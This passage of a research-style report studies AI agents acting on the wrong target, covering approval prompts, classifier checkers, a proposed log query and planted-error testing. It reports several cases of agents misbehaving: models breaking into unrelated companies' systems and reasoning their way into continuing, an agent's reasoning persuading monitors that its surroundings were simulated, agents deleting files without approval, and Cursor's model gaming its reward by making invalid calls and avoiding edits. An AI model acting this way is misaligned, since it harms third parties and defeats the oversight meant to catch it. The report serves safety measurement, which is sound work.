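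The other three incidents fit the definition less well. In one, a model published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, so the model never selected those systems. In the other two, the models could not reach their assigned targets and broke into unrelated organisations' systems instead. Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents found by then as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September the company had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

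Other developers have had similar incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test, and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The break-ins alone don't establish whether these were misdirected actions, because that depends on what the models were aiming at.

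Some well-known incidents involve no wrong target. In one, an agent worked in the right inbox but without its user's approval. According to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), the Meta safety researcher Summer Yue told an agent called OpenClaw to confirm before acting, and it started deleting her email anyway. She later explained that the agent had lost the instruction because her inbox was so large.

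### Why incident reports give no error rate

The largest collection of incidents so far is in Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, who gathered 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from the pages where programmers report software faults. The number of such reports is a product of four things:

reports = actions taken × share that go wrong × share noticed × share made public

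Only the left-hand side, the number of reports, is known. For example, the collection has 97 reports about Claude Code and 37 about Cursor. If people used Claude Code for three times as many file operations as Cursor and reported both tools' errors equally often, Claude Code would have the lower error rate.

The categories don't isolate misdirected actions either. Zhong and colleagues attribute 50 reports to the wrong scope and 27 to incorrect use of a tool, with some overlap. One agent was asked to delete only the files it had created but deleted all of a project's code, which exceeded the request. Another tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line reads an unescaped "~" as that directory. The classification counts this as a tool error, although the agent took the right action on the wrong target.

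The incident reports include almost no unnoticed errors. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the reports that showed when they became aware of it. This figure is probably far too high for errors in general, since users can't report errors they never notice. The 8% of cases in which the affected user stayed unaware are in the collection only because security researchers reported them. Hospitals had the same problem when they relied on voluntary staff reports. Users also can't count on the agent to alert them, since in 68% of the reports that described its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In the security exercises, too, the first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions.

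A developer that searches its own logs can find errors nobody reported, but it still has to choose what to divide by. In July Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and had found six runs that entered real systems. By September it had found a seventh and had searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds:

6 ÷ 141,006 = 4.3 per 100,000 runs

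7 ÷ 481,000,000 = 0.0015 per 100,000 transcripts

The second figure is nearly 3,000 times lower because the wider search mostly added transcripts with little opportunity for this error, not because the models had become safer. A useful rate would count only runs in which the model could reach a system it might mistake for its target.

The first search also missed an incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. Even with complete logs, an incomplete search can therefore undercount incidents.

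### What users approve

Many coding agents show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse a single action before it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans that the agent presents.

The 97% approval rate could come from either careful or careless reviewing. If 3% of the prompts were for actions the user didn't want, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%, but so would someone who refused 3% of prompts at random. To tell the two apart, we would need to know which of the approved actions were wrong.

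The contrast with plans is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. A plan describes in words what the agent will do and why, so users can compare it with what they want, whereas a single command may show only a step and an identifier. The deletion request at PocketOS identified the volume only by a string beginning "3d2c42fb". A reviewer could have seen that the agent was about to delete a volume, but not that it was the live one. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% is not a rate of errors caught.

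Users are also asked to approve only some of an agent's actions. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point turned prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts off. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. They recommend that permission systems separate what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. This distinction matters for misdirected actions because an agent may be allowed to take an action that the user did not intend.

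*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so people who approve more are not necessarily supervising less. An interruption can stop a long task that is going wrong, but it comes too late to prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

### Planted commands

Measuring how often reviewers catch bad actions requires knowing which actions are bad, so Anthropic planted dangerous commands in a study of human reviewers. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with those of its classifier,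 the program that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The published head-to-head counts allow a full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both reviewers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught the 116 commands the classifier missed at the same rate as the rest, they would have caught about 16 of them. They caught six, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to recognise too. A second reviewer adds less protection than its overall catch rate suggests when it tends to miss the same commands as the first.

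Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits with attention fading through repetition, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Randomly assigning when the command appeared would partly solve this problem, as long as few testers dropped out before reaching it.

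The result may not apply to people working on their own projects, because the testers were in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Their task also differed from catching misdirected actions. A command that would wipe a disk looks dangerous to anyone who reads it, but cancelling job 4127 instead of job 4172 looks ordinary. Users might miss such an action more often because nothing about it is alarming, or less often because they know which job is theirs.

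Human reviewers did much better in a smaller study independent of Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused those seven 59.6% of the time.

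Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. The participants saw 18 prompts instead of dozens, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including any recipient or amount. More than a third of the actions were unwanted, so participants soon had reason to look for them.

The number of prompts seems to matter less than expected, at least in a short session. In another group, a model approved eight of the harmless actions and people decided on the other ten. These participants refused 53.9% of the unwanted actions, no better than the people who saw all 18.

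How an action looked mattered a great deal. Of the 34 people asked to approve each action, 27 refused to let the assistant announce publicly that they were travelling, but only four refused a call to the airport to confirm the flight. Both actions were outside the task, but the call sounded helpful. A misdirected action is likely to resemble the call more than the post, because it does the kind of thing the user asked for.

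### The classifier's earlier results

Anthropic tested the classifier before the tester study, using actions from its own employees' sessions. In the classifier's first stage, a fast filter passes or flags each action. A slower second stage then reasons about the flagged actions. The second stage can release a flagged action but doesn't receive the ones that passed, so it reduces false alarms but increases misses.

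| | False alarms in 10,000 ordinary calls | Missed among 52 overreaching actions |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

On the ordinary calls, the second stage cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40. The miss rate is much less certain because it comes from only 52 actions. If the classifier missed nine of them, the exact 95% interval is 8% to 30%. That interval is only approximate, and 6.6% of 52 isn't a whole number, so these figures may be averages over repeated runs.

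The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so all of them are errors that somebody noticed. The test therefore probably leaves out the most ordinary-looking misdirected actions. Wrong-patient counts based on clinicians' corrections have the same limitation.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. In one example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that it is not a substitute for such review on high-stakes systems.

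The classifier does not review every action. Claude Code lets an agent edit files inside the project without review, because users can inspect and reverse those edits later. If the agent edits the wrong file in the right project, nothing checks the edit beforehand.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This doesn't establish that auto mode is safer, because the rates cover only flagged sessions. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the rates among all sessions would be 0.063% and 0.072%, and auto mode would look slightly worse. Users also chose which mode to work in, and a model graded the harm.

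Anthropic ran or commissioned all of these studies, and it sells the product that did best in them. The advantage in the tester study is too large to dismiss for that reason, but it was measured on the kind of commands the classifier was built to stop. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through.

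### Ordinary actions on the wrong target

Independent tests with ordinary-looking actions have found far higher miss rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code requests that left the target or scope unclear. Auto mode failed to stop 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions, partly because many changes never reached the classifier.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three products on the same 128 tasks. The agents had to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and branches, and an action was out of scope if any of its targets was outside the permitted set. Most of the out-of-scope actions therefore resemble misdirection or excess.

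| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Claude Code's classifier blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the permitted ones, so it could barely tell them apart. Its results were also unstable. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it missed 10 the first time and 16 the second.

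How often the agents acted out of scope depended heavily on how the request identified the target. Each row below covers 32 requests and shows the share that led to at least one out-of-scope action.

| How the request identified the target | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| By name | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| By one ticket number | 6% | 44% | 22% |
| By a range of tickets | 38% | 63% | 34% |
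| By a range, without the word "my" | 31% | 75% | 31% |

The agents almost never acted on the wrong target when the user named it. The errors arose when they had to work out which objects the user meant.

In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule that made the action wrong appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, so many of the checkers' misses were understandable. For example, one user asked an agent to delete old experiment files in a range of tickets, but the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files. A careful human reviewer without the key would have had to guess or ask. The high miss rates therefore apply to cases where nobody states the scope, and they don't estimate how often checkers fail in ordinary use.

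The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying which objects the agent could change. On the same set of actions, including the 132, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it blocked fell from 42% to 2%. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. However, the sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Users would sometimes leave out a condition, and the study didn't test incomplete sentences.

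Stating the scope did not remove every error. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 out-of-scope actions as having little authorisation but only medium risk, and it approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible. A checker that weighs risk this way will tend to let misdirected actions through, since deleting one file or cancelling one job seldom looks serious.

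### What a checker loses without tool results

Claude Code's classifier doesn't receive the results that tools return, so it can't determine whether the agent looked up an identifier such as "job abc123" or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation.

Anthropic hides the results mainly because an attacker might plant instructions in them that mislead the classifier. It also hides the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't argue the classifier into approving an action. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on the company's set of overreaching actions. The security incidents illustrate the danger of trusting explanations. Monitors that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious case, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that its surroundings were simulated.

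According to Anthropic, the classifier rarely needs the results the agent has read. If an agent sends passwords to an unknown website, the action is wrong whatever the agent read beforehand. That argument works for plainly dangerous commands, but not for a job cancellation, which is right or wrong depending on whose job it is.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues measured how much the missing information weakens checking. They built a single checker modelled on Qwen Code's, ran it with nine AI models, and varied both the request and the information about the target. The table shows the share of out-of-scope actions the checker missed.

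| Information given to the checker | Original request | Scope stated |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and tool calls | 58% | 9% |
| Tool results added | 62% | 2% |
| Current details of each target, such as its owner, also added | 59% | 1% |

Tool results made no useful difference unless the request specified the scope. A result showing that a job belongs to Maria doesn't help a checker that has no rule protecting other people's jobs. With that rule, the checker needs the owner's identity to apply it. For job cancellations with the scope specified, the checker missed 60% of out-of-scope actions without tool results and 4% with them.

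None of the tool results in this comparison contained an attack, so the study can't show how many malicious actions a checker would approve if it read tool results that did.

A checker could also get selected facts about the target without reading everything the agent has read. Anthropic now gives its classifier the current state of the code repository when a command could discard unsaved work, and tells it whether the destination is public or private before code leaves the user's machine. Those facts concern code, though, and would not identify the owner of job abc123.

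## Building a log measure for agent systems

Hospitals got a usable error rate by searching their logs for the pattern of entries that clinicians create when they correct a wrong-patient order. Agent systems log their actions in at least as much detail, so a similar search should be possible, but nobody appears to have published one. The measure below is a proposal. No one has tested its query, and the worked example uses invented numbers.

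### Corrections as evidence of agent errors

Researchers already use corrections to find other kinds of agent error. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched 20,574 coding-agent sessions for places where a developer objected to what the agent had done. A language model extracted 29,896 candidate episodes, and a second pass kept the 16,118 that the conversation supported. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The study has no category for wrong targets, but its examples include agents that committed work to the wrong branch or put the wrong page on a live website.

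*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) divides such objections into corrections, reports that something is broken, and rejections, in which the user undoes or refuses the work. Users objected after about 46% of prompts, so an objection alone is weak evidence that the target was wrong. Some objections do concern the target, as in one session where the agent kept changing the wrong animation parameter even after the user's correction.

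Another signal is how often people undo an agent's work. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) counts reverts, in which a programmer cancels an earlier code change. Programmers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's changes and 1.6% of human ones, but they reverted changes by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often than human ones. A revert shows that somebody no longer wanted the change, but it doesn't show what was wrong with it.

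Companies also use signals that users give unintentionally. *UXBench* (2026), a benchmark of user experience, infers dissatisfaction partly from how soon the user writes again, because people rarely press the "dislike" button. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on users' reactions. Cursor also compares versions of the model by how often the agent's edits stay in the code and how often users send a dissatisfied follow-up. Anthropic drew its test set of 52 overreaching actions partly from actions its employees had refused.

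These signals don't show what kind of error occurred, and neither do the hospital searches for rapidly discontinued orders. None of these agent studies searches for the same action repeated on a different target, which is the step that would identify a wrong target.

### The proposed query

Suppose a user asks an agent to share a budget with Alex. The agent gives access to Alex Kumar, removes it a minute later, and gives the same access to Alex Chen. The proposed query would find this sequence as follows:

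1. Take every completed call that changed something and that has a known reversing action.
2. Look for a later call that reverses the change on the same target.
3. Look for another call to the same tool, within the same task, that differs from the original only in its target.
4. If both exist, flag one event and record who prompted the reversal.

With t₁ as the time of the first call, r as the reversal and t₂ as the second call, the conditions are:

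r − t₁ ≤ w₁, and t₂ − r ≤ w₂

same task, same tool, same other arguments, different target

The limits w₁ and w₂ would come from data. The "same other arguments" condition needs leeway, since an email that begins "Dear Mr Kumar" should begin "Dear Mr Chen" the second time. An agent might also give Chen access before removing Kumar's, so a variant of the query should accept the last two calls in either order.

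To run the query and check its results, a company would need to log the following:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Task and agent identifiers | Link calls made for the same request, including by several agents |
| Time and step number | Apply the limits |
| Tool and arguments as the receiving program got them | Separate wrong choices from calls that other software altered |
| Permanent identifier of each target | Tell apart targets that share a name or change names |
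| Outcome, and the target's state before and after | Exclude failed calls and confirm reversals |
| User's messages and own actions in the application | Establish who corrected the error |
| Source of each target's identifier | Help reviewers see how the agent chose it |

Someone would also have to define a reversing action for each tool:

| Action | Reversing action | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Share a file | Remove that person's access | The person may already have read it |
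| Move a file to the bin | Restore it | Impossible once someone empties the bin |
| Close a ticket | Reopen it | The customer may already have had a notice |
| Move a meeting | Move it back | The log must contain the old time |
| Change a field in a record | Write back the old value | This may erase somebody's later change |
| Cancel a computing job | Submit it again | The job loses its progress |
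| Send an email | Usually none | The query needs a substitute |

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) rated 536 agent tools by whether their effects can be undone. Of the 203 tools that change something, they rated 31 as fully restorable, 18 as reversible at a limited cost (together 24%), 39 as needing a person's help or open-ended effort, and 115 as irreversible. These are draft ratings. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the 536 with AI assistance, he agreed with 75 and judged 67 of the tools harder to undo than first rated.

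The proposed measure could cover more than 24% of these tools, because it needs only evidence of a correction, even if full recovery is impossible. Removing Kumar's access to the budget file doesn't undo what he has already read, but it still suggests that the agent shared the file with the wrong person.

The query also needs to check that an undo command reversed the right change. Waghmare and Sufi tested a standard way to remove the latest change from a code repository. When a colleague had added a change after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's change from the branch and left the agent's in place, so the undo was itself a misdirected action. A query that searched only for the command would count this as a successful reversal. The query should instead compare the target's state before the error with its state after the reversal.

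For sent messages, the query could instead look for the same text going to a second recipient, along with a note asking the first to disregard it. This is weaker evidence, and it misses every case in which nobody sends the note. Permanent deletions are harder to check, because if an agent deletes one file and then another, the log looks the same whether the first deletion was a mistake or the user wanted both files gone. The proposed rate should therefore cover only actions with a usable reversal pattern, both in the errors it counts and in its denominator, which means it would leave out some of the most harmful errors.

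### Self-corrections and user corrections

An event would count as a self-correction if the agent reversed its action before the user objected. It would count as a user correction if the user objected first or undid the action by hand. The two need separate totals because an agent can correct itself if it reads something that contradicts its choice, while a user has to look at the result and know what it should have been.

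Published figures for self-correction vary widely. Of the 1,504 episodes whose endings Tang and colleagues could see, agents fixed 3.0% unprompted and 91.5% after an objection, and developers took over in the other 5.5%. But the study included only episodes in which a developer objected, so the 3.0% leaves out errors that agents fixed before anyone complained.

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) instead looked for every error in 1,259 recorded attempts at tasks on websites and desktop applications. They found 1,403 errors, and agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help. In one small misdirected action, an agent searching for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, recognised the problem at the next step, and reopened the airline's site three steps later. The study also counted errors such as going back and forth between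 two pages, so the 52% isn't an estimate of how often agents recover from misdirected actions.

In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of recognising the error. A search for phrases such as "I made a mistake" would miss these, so the proposed query uses only the agent's actions.

How often users correct errors depends on who the users are. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reports a share of 85.6% for the least skilled users and 22.1% for the most skilled. Both papers studied conversations rather than agents' actions, and people may notice a missing file sooner than a wrong answer. But if the same pattern holds for agents, a company whose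 users gain experience will see more user corrections even if its agent makes no more errors.

### False alarms

About 76% of the events flagged at Montefiore were real errors, but that figure can't be applied to agents. The hospital query excludes computer-generated orders, so it would exclude every agent call. The interviews established why clinicians usually cancel an order and place it again for another patient, but an agent may do the same for other reasons.

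The proposed query ignores calls that failed or never ran, partly because agents retry. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, it returns the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. It stops the agent only after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. A session may therefore contain many similar calls, of which only the last ran.

The query also matches ordinary troubleshooting. For example, an agent might change a setting on one test server, see no improvement, undo the change and try another server. The query should exclude an event only if both targets are test systems, because confusing a test system with a live one is among the errors that matter most, as the PocketOS case showed.

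Users also change their minds. Someone may ask an agent to share a file with Kumar and then decide that Chen should have it instead. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to classify users' behaviour and found a change of goal in 4.6% of sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code and 8.0% of other sessions. A reader of the log alone often can't tell a change of mind from a correction, particularly if the user only says "give it to Chen instead".

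### Errors the agent never notices

An agent that has misread a request may have no reason to reverse its action. If it believes that "Alex" means Kumar, a message confirming that Kumar now has access looks like success. Misdirected actions usually produce no error message. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents handle faulty tools, cites earlier findings that such silent errors are harder to catch than errors that produce a message.

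Agents may not correct a mistake even when they have evidence of it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined failed runs and found 68 in which the record contradicted the mistake before the failure became apparent. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. We can't use 7 out of 68 as the proposed measure's recall, because corrections were least likely to have worked in runs that failed. But we shouldn't assume that agents catch most of their wrong targets.

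Some agents try to reverse an error and fail. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes a case in which a user asked Google's Gemini coding agent to move files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent assumed it had worked, and each move then destroyed a file. When the user asked for the files back, the agent looked for them in the folder that had never existed. The proposed query would miss this case because the agent never completed a reversal. A company should count failed reversals separately, since they are more likely to have left lasting damage.

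### Checking the flagged events with users

To estimate the positive predictive value, a company would have to ask users what they had wanted. It could send a short message to the users involved in a random sample of flagged events, including some at night and on weekends, soon after each event. A reasonable maximum delay would be six hours, the limit Spector and colleagues set for their telephone interviews. Because asking whether the agent made a mistake would suggest the answer, the message should ask an open question, such as "Who did you want to have this file, and why did access change?"

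The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute for a log measure. In Anthropic's replays of a break-in, a model's answer about whether it had permission changed with the wording of the question.

Two reviewers would then classify each event from the user's answer and the log, following the hospital procedure. They should report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far their agreement exceeds chance agreement.

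A language model could sort the events beforehand, but it shouldn't make the final decision. When Tang and colleagues read 100 of the episodes from their first pass, they found that the model had flagged behaviour as inappropriate even when the developer had expressed no dissatisfaction. The second pass discarded 46% of the candidates.

The time limits should start out long. For one of their new measures, Spector and colleagues looked at cancellations up to 12 hours after an order and found that more than half came within 30 minutes. Agents' self-corrections and users' corrections will probably need different limits. Duan and colleagues found that agents often recovered within a few steps. Because one step may take a second and another an hour, the limit on self-corrections could be a number of steps. The timing of user corrections depends on when the user comes back. Jackson and colleagues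 say that Cursor currently gets feedback within an hour of an edit, but they expect users to return only every few hours or less often when tasks are longer. A company could interview users about events across a wide range of delays, then choose the limits that let a trial use the smallest sample.

Researchers could try part of this without a company's help. *AgentLogs* (2026) contains 635,886 sessions, nearly all from GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, and SWE-chat contains about two million tool calls. Either might show how often the sequence occurs in coding work, but would not show how many of the events were errors, because it is too late to ask the users while they remember.

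### A worked example

Suppose a company's agents make two million state-changing calls that another action can reverse, and the query flags 1,400 self-corrections. Researchers investigate 150 of these and confirm that 96 involved a wrong target.

96 ÷ 150 = 64%

1,400 × 0.64 = 896 misdirected actions

896 ÷ 2,000,000 × 100,000 = 45 per 100,000 calls

An exact 95% interval for the 64% is about 56% to 72%, which would put the rate between 39 and 50. The rate covers only errors that agents made and then corrected. To estimate the total, we need the recall, which hospitals have never been able to measure because nobody would deliberately place wrong-patient orders to see whether doctors notice. A company, however, can plant errors in a sandbox, a copy of its systems where mistakes do no harm.

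Suppose the researchers plant 200 wrong targets there. The agents notice and reverse 50, and the query flags all 50.

50 ÷ 200 = 25% recall

896 ÷ 0.25 = 3,584 misdirected actions

3,584 ÷ 2,000,000 × 100,000 = 179 per 100,000 calls

The interval for the recall is about 19% to 32%, so even if the 896 were exact, the total rate could be from about 140 to 230. The recall also applies only to self-corrections, because no users took part in the sandbox test. If the 1,400 events had included user corrections, dividing by 0.25 would have been wrong.

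### Why planted errors may mislead

The larger uncertainty is whether agents notice planted errors as often as their own. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) shows one way to plant them. After the agent writes its first call, the software replaces one argument with a wrong but valid value, such as another patient's identifier. The agent receives the result of the altered call and continues.

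Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs from seven older models. In each pair, the same model did the same task with and without the swap. The share of wrong final answers was 52.4% without the swap and 74.5% with it. Among runs in which the altered call and all later ones executed without errors, the increase was 44.7 percentage points. The agents failed to recover from many of the swaps, but the study scored their answers and didn't count reversals, so it gives no figure for recall.

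In a swap of this kind, the agent asks for one patient and gets another, so it could detect the error by comparing the result with its request. An agent that misreads "Alex" asks for Kumar and gets Kumar, so there is no mismatch to notice. Recall measured on swapped targets would therefore probably overestimate recall on misread requests, which may be the more common error.

Two studies of text support this concern. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models mostly corrected errors in their own output less readily than the same errors from another source, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend planted errors in good answers, sometimes by swapping one name for another. Without any feedback, a large model fixed 86.3% of the planted errors but only 70% of the problems that real users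 had complained about. The 70% figure is less reliable, because human reviewers often disagreed with the automatic judge about whether a real problem had been fixed.

The table applies each of these gaps to the worked example as a proportional reduction in recall, which is only a rough way to gauge its importance.

| Assumption about agents' own errors | Recall | Errors per 100,000 calls |
|---|---|---|
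| Agents notice them as often as planted ones | 25% | 179 |
| The gap is as large as in Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 20% | 221 |
| The gap is as large as in *Self-Correction Bench* | 9% | 505 |

The planted test could instead understate recall, because sandbox tasks are usually short and an agent in a long real task may come across evidence of its mistake much later. The true rate would then be below 179.

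A better test would let agents make their own mistakes. Researchers could rerun Suresh Babu and Indukuri's tasks, let the agents continue after a wrong call, and count how many errors they reverse. These errors would be real misreadings, but the result would still depend on the mix of tasks. If the test consisted mostly of requests that the files can't settle, recall would be close to zero.

### Comparing safeguards

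The proposed measure could serve as the main outcome of a randomised trial. A company might assign half its customer accounts to a version of the agent that must look up every matching target before it acts. It should randomise accounts rather than single calls, because one misreading can affect many calls in the same task.

In the worked example, the query flags 70 events per 100,000 calls, and 45 of them are real errors. A safeguard that halved the real errors and left the false alarms alone would reduce the flagged events to about 48 per 100,000. If calls were independent, about 184,000 calls in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting this drop. Calls are not independent in practice, but even five times as many would fit within the two million.

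As in the hospital trials, though, a safeguard can also change how many errors agents correct. Suppose the lookup reduces errors by 20% and also helps agents notice the ones they still make, so that recall rises from 25% to 40%:

0.80 × (0.40 ÷ 0.25) = 1.28

For every 100 errors agents made before the safeguard, the number left uncorrected would fall from 75 to 48. But the count of corrected errors would rise by 28%, so the safeguard would look harmful if judged by that count.

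Unlike a hospital, a company could check for this by running the planted-error test on both versions and dividing each version's count by its own recall. If planted errors overstate recall by the same factor for both versions, the bias cancels out of the comparison, so the test is more useful for comparing safeguards than for estimating an absolute rate. User corrections, a second outcome, should also fall if the safeguard leaves fewer wrong-target actions for users to find, provided it doesn't change how closely they look.

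Comparisons between models need the same adjustment, because a model that corrects more of its errors would have a higher count than an equally error-prone model that corrects fewer. Duan and colleagues' three desktop models worked on largely the same tasks and recovered from 46%, 61% and 66% of their errors.

### Training an agent against the measure

Using the count as a training signal would be much riskier than using it in a trial. Reinforcement learning makes a model less likely to repeat behaviour that is penalised. If every flagged event brought a penalty, an agent that shared a file with Kumar and then fixed the error would receive one, while an agent that left Kumar with access would not, so the easiest way to avoid the penalty would be to stop correcting mistakes.

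In the worked example, an agent that learned not to correct its errors would lower its measured rate from 45 per 100,000 calls to zero. It would still make 179 errors per 100,000 calls, and the number left uncorrected would rise from 134 to 179. An agent could also avoid the penalty by waiting until the time limit had passed, or by making the second call with a different tool. Rewarding corrections instead would let an agent increase its reward by making errors and then fixing them.

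Cursor's experience shows that models do find such gaps. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the model had made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, to avoid a penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make this kind of cheating easier to spot, because they complain when they don't get what they want. That protection would be weak for misdirected actions that users never notice.

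Even if the count is kept out of the reward, a company that repeatedly releases whichever version has the fewest flagged events may gradually select agents that correct themselves less. Repeating the planted-error test on each version before release would help reveal this. If flagged events fall while recall on the planted errors stays at 25%, the agent is probably making fewer mistakes. If recall also falls, the agent may just be leaving more mistakes uncorrected.

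## Which hospital safeguards carry over to agents

Hospitals have tried several safeguards against wrong-patient orders, and most make the clinician recheck the patient's identity. This works on slips because the clinician knows which patient the order is for. An agent that has misread a request doesn't know the right target, but the person who made the request usually does. A hospital safeguard is therefore more likely to work for agents if it uses what the user knows, or if a server enforces a limit that somebody set beforehand.

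| Hospital safeguard | How it is meant to help clinicians | Closest agent version |
|---|---|---|
| Re-entering identity | Makes them recall or look up the patient's details | A separate program finds the target from the user's words |
| Distinct names and photographs | Make the wrong chart look wrong | Labels that give a target's owner and purpose |
| Check digits | Reject mistyped numbers | Reject garbled identifiers |
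| Name alerts | Warn of another patient with a similar name | Ask when a search returns several close matches |
| One record at a time | Keeps a second chart off the screen | A credential that works for one target only |
| One-click identity alert | Shows whose chart is open | A question that names the target and its nearest rival |

### Re-entering identity

In the hospital trial, typing a patient's initials, gender and age prevented more errors than clicking an alert did, probably because clinicians had to remember the patient or look at the chart. An agent has no separate memory of the person the user meant, so if it has to retype an identifier, it will copy it from the same context that supplied the first one.

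Suppose a user writes "share the budget with Alex from the launch team". Alex Chen is on the launch team, but the agent misreads the staff directory and notes down the address of Alex Kumar, who works in customer success.

| Check | First copy | Second copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent retypes the address from its notes | Kumar | Kumar | Passes |
| The agent looks up the owner of that address | Kumar | Alex Kumar, customer success | Passes if only "Alex" has to match |
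| A separate program searches for "Alex from the launch team" | Kumar | Chen | Blocks the call |
| The same program, if the user wrote only "Alex" | Kumar | Chen or Kumar | Asks the user |

In the first row, the two copies match because they contain the same error. A match is equally uninformative when a nurse scans a copy of a patient's wristband. Weatherford and colleagues point out that a palm or fingerprint scan avoids this problem because it works only when the patient is present.

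The value of a second check depends on how often it repeats the first mistake:

undetected errors = wrong first choices × share that the check repeats

If an agent chooses wrongly in 200 of 10,000 actions, retyping leaves all 200 errors undetected. A check that makes the same mistake in a quarter of those cases leaves 50 undetected. Using a different model for the check doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. In the experiment by Suresh Babu and Indukuri, five models from three developers all failed the same eight timing tasks, so a second model would probably have caught few of those errors.

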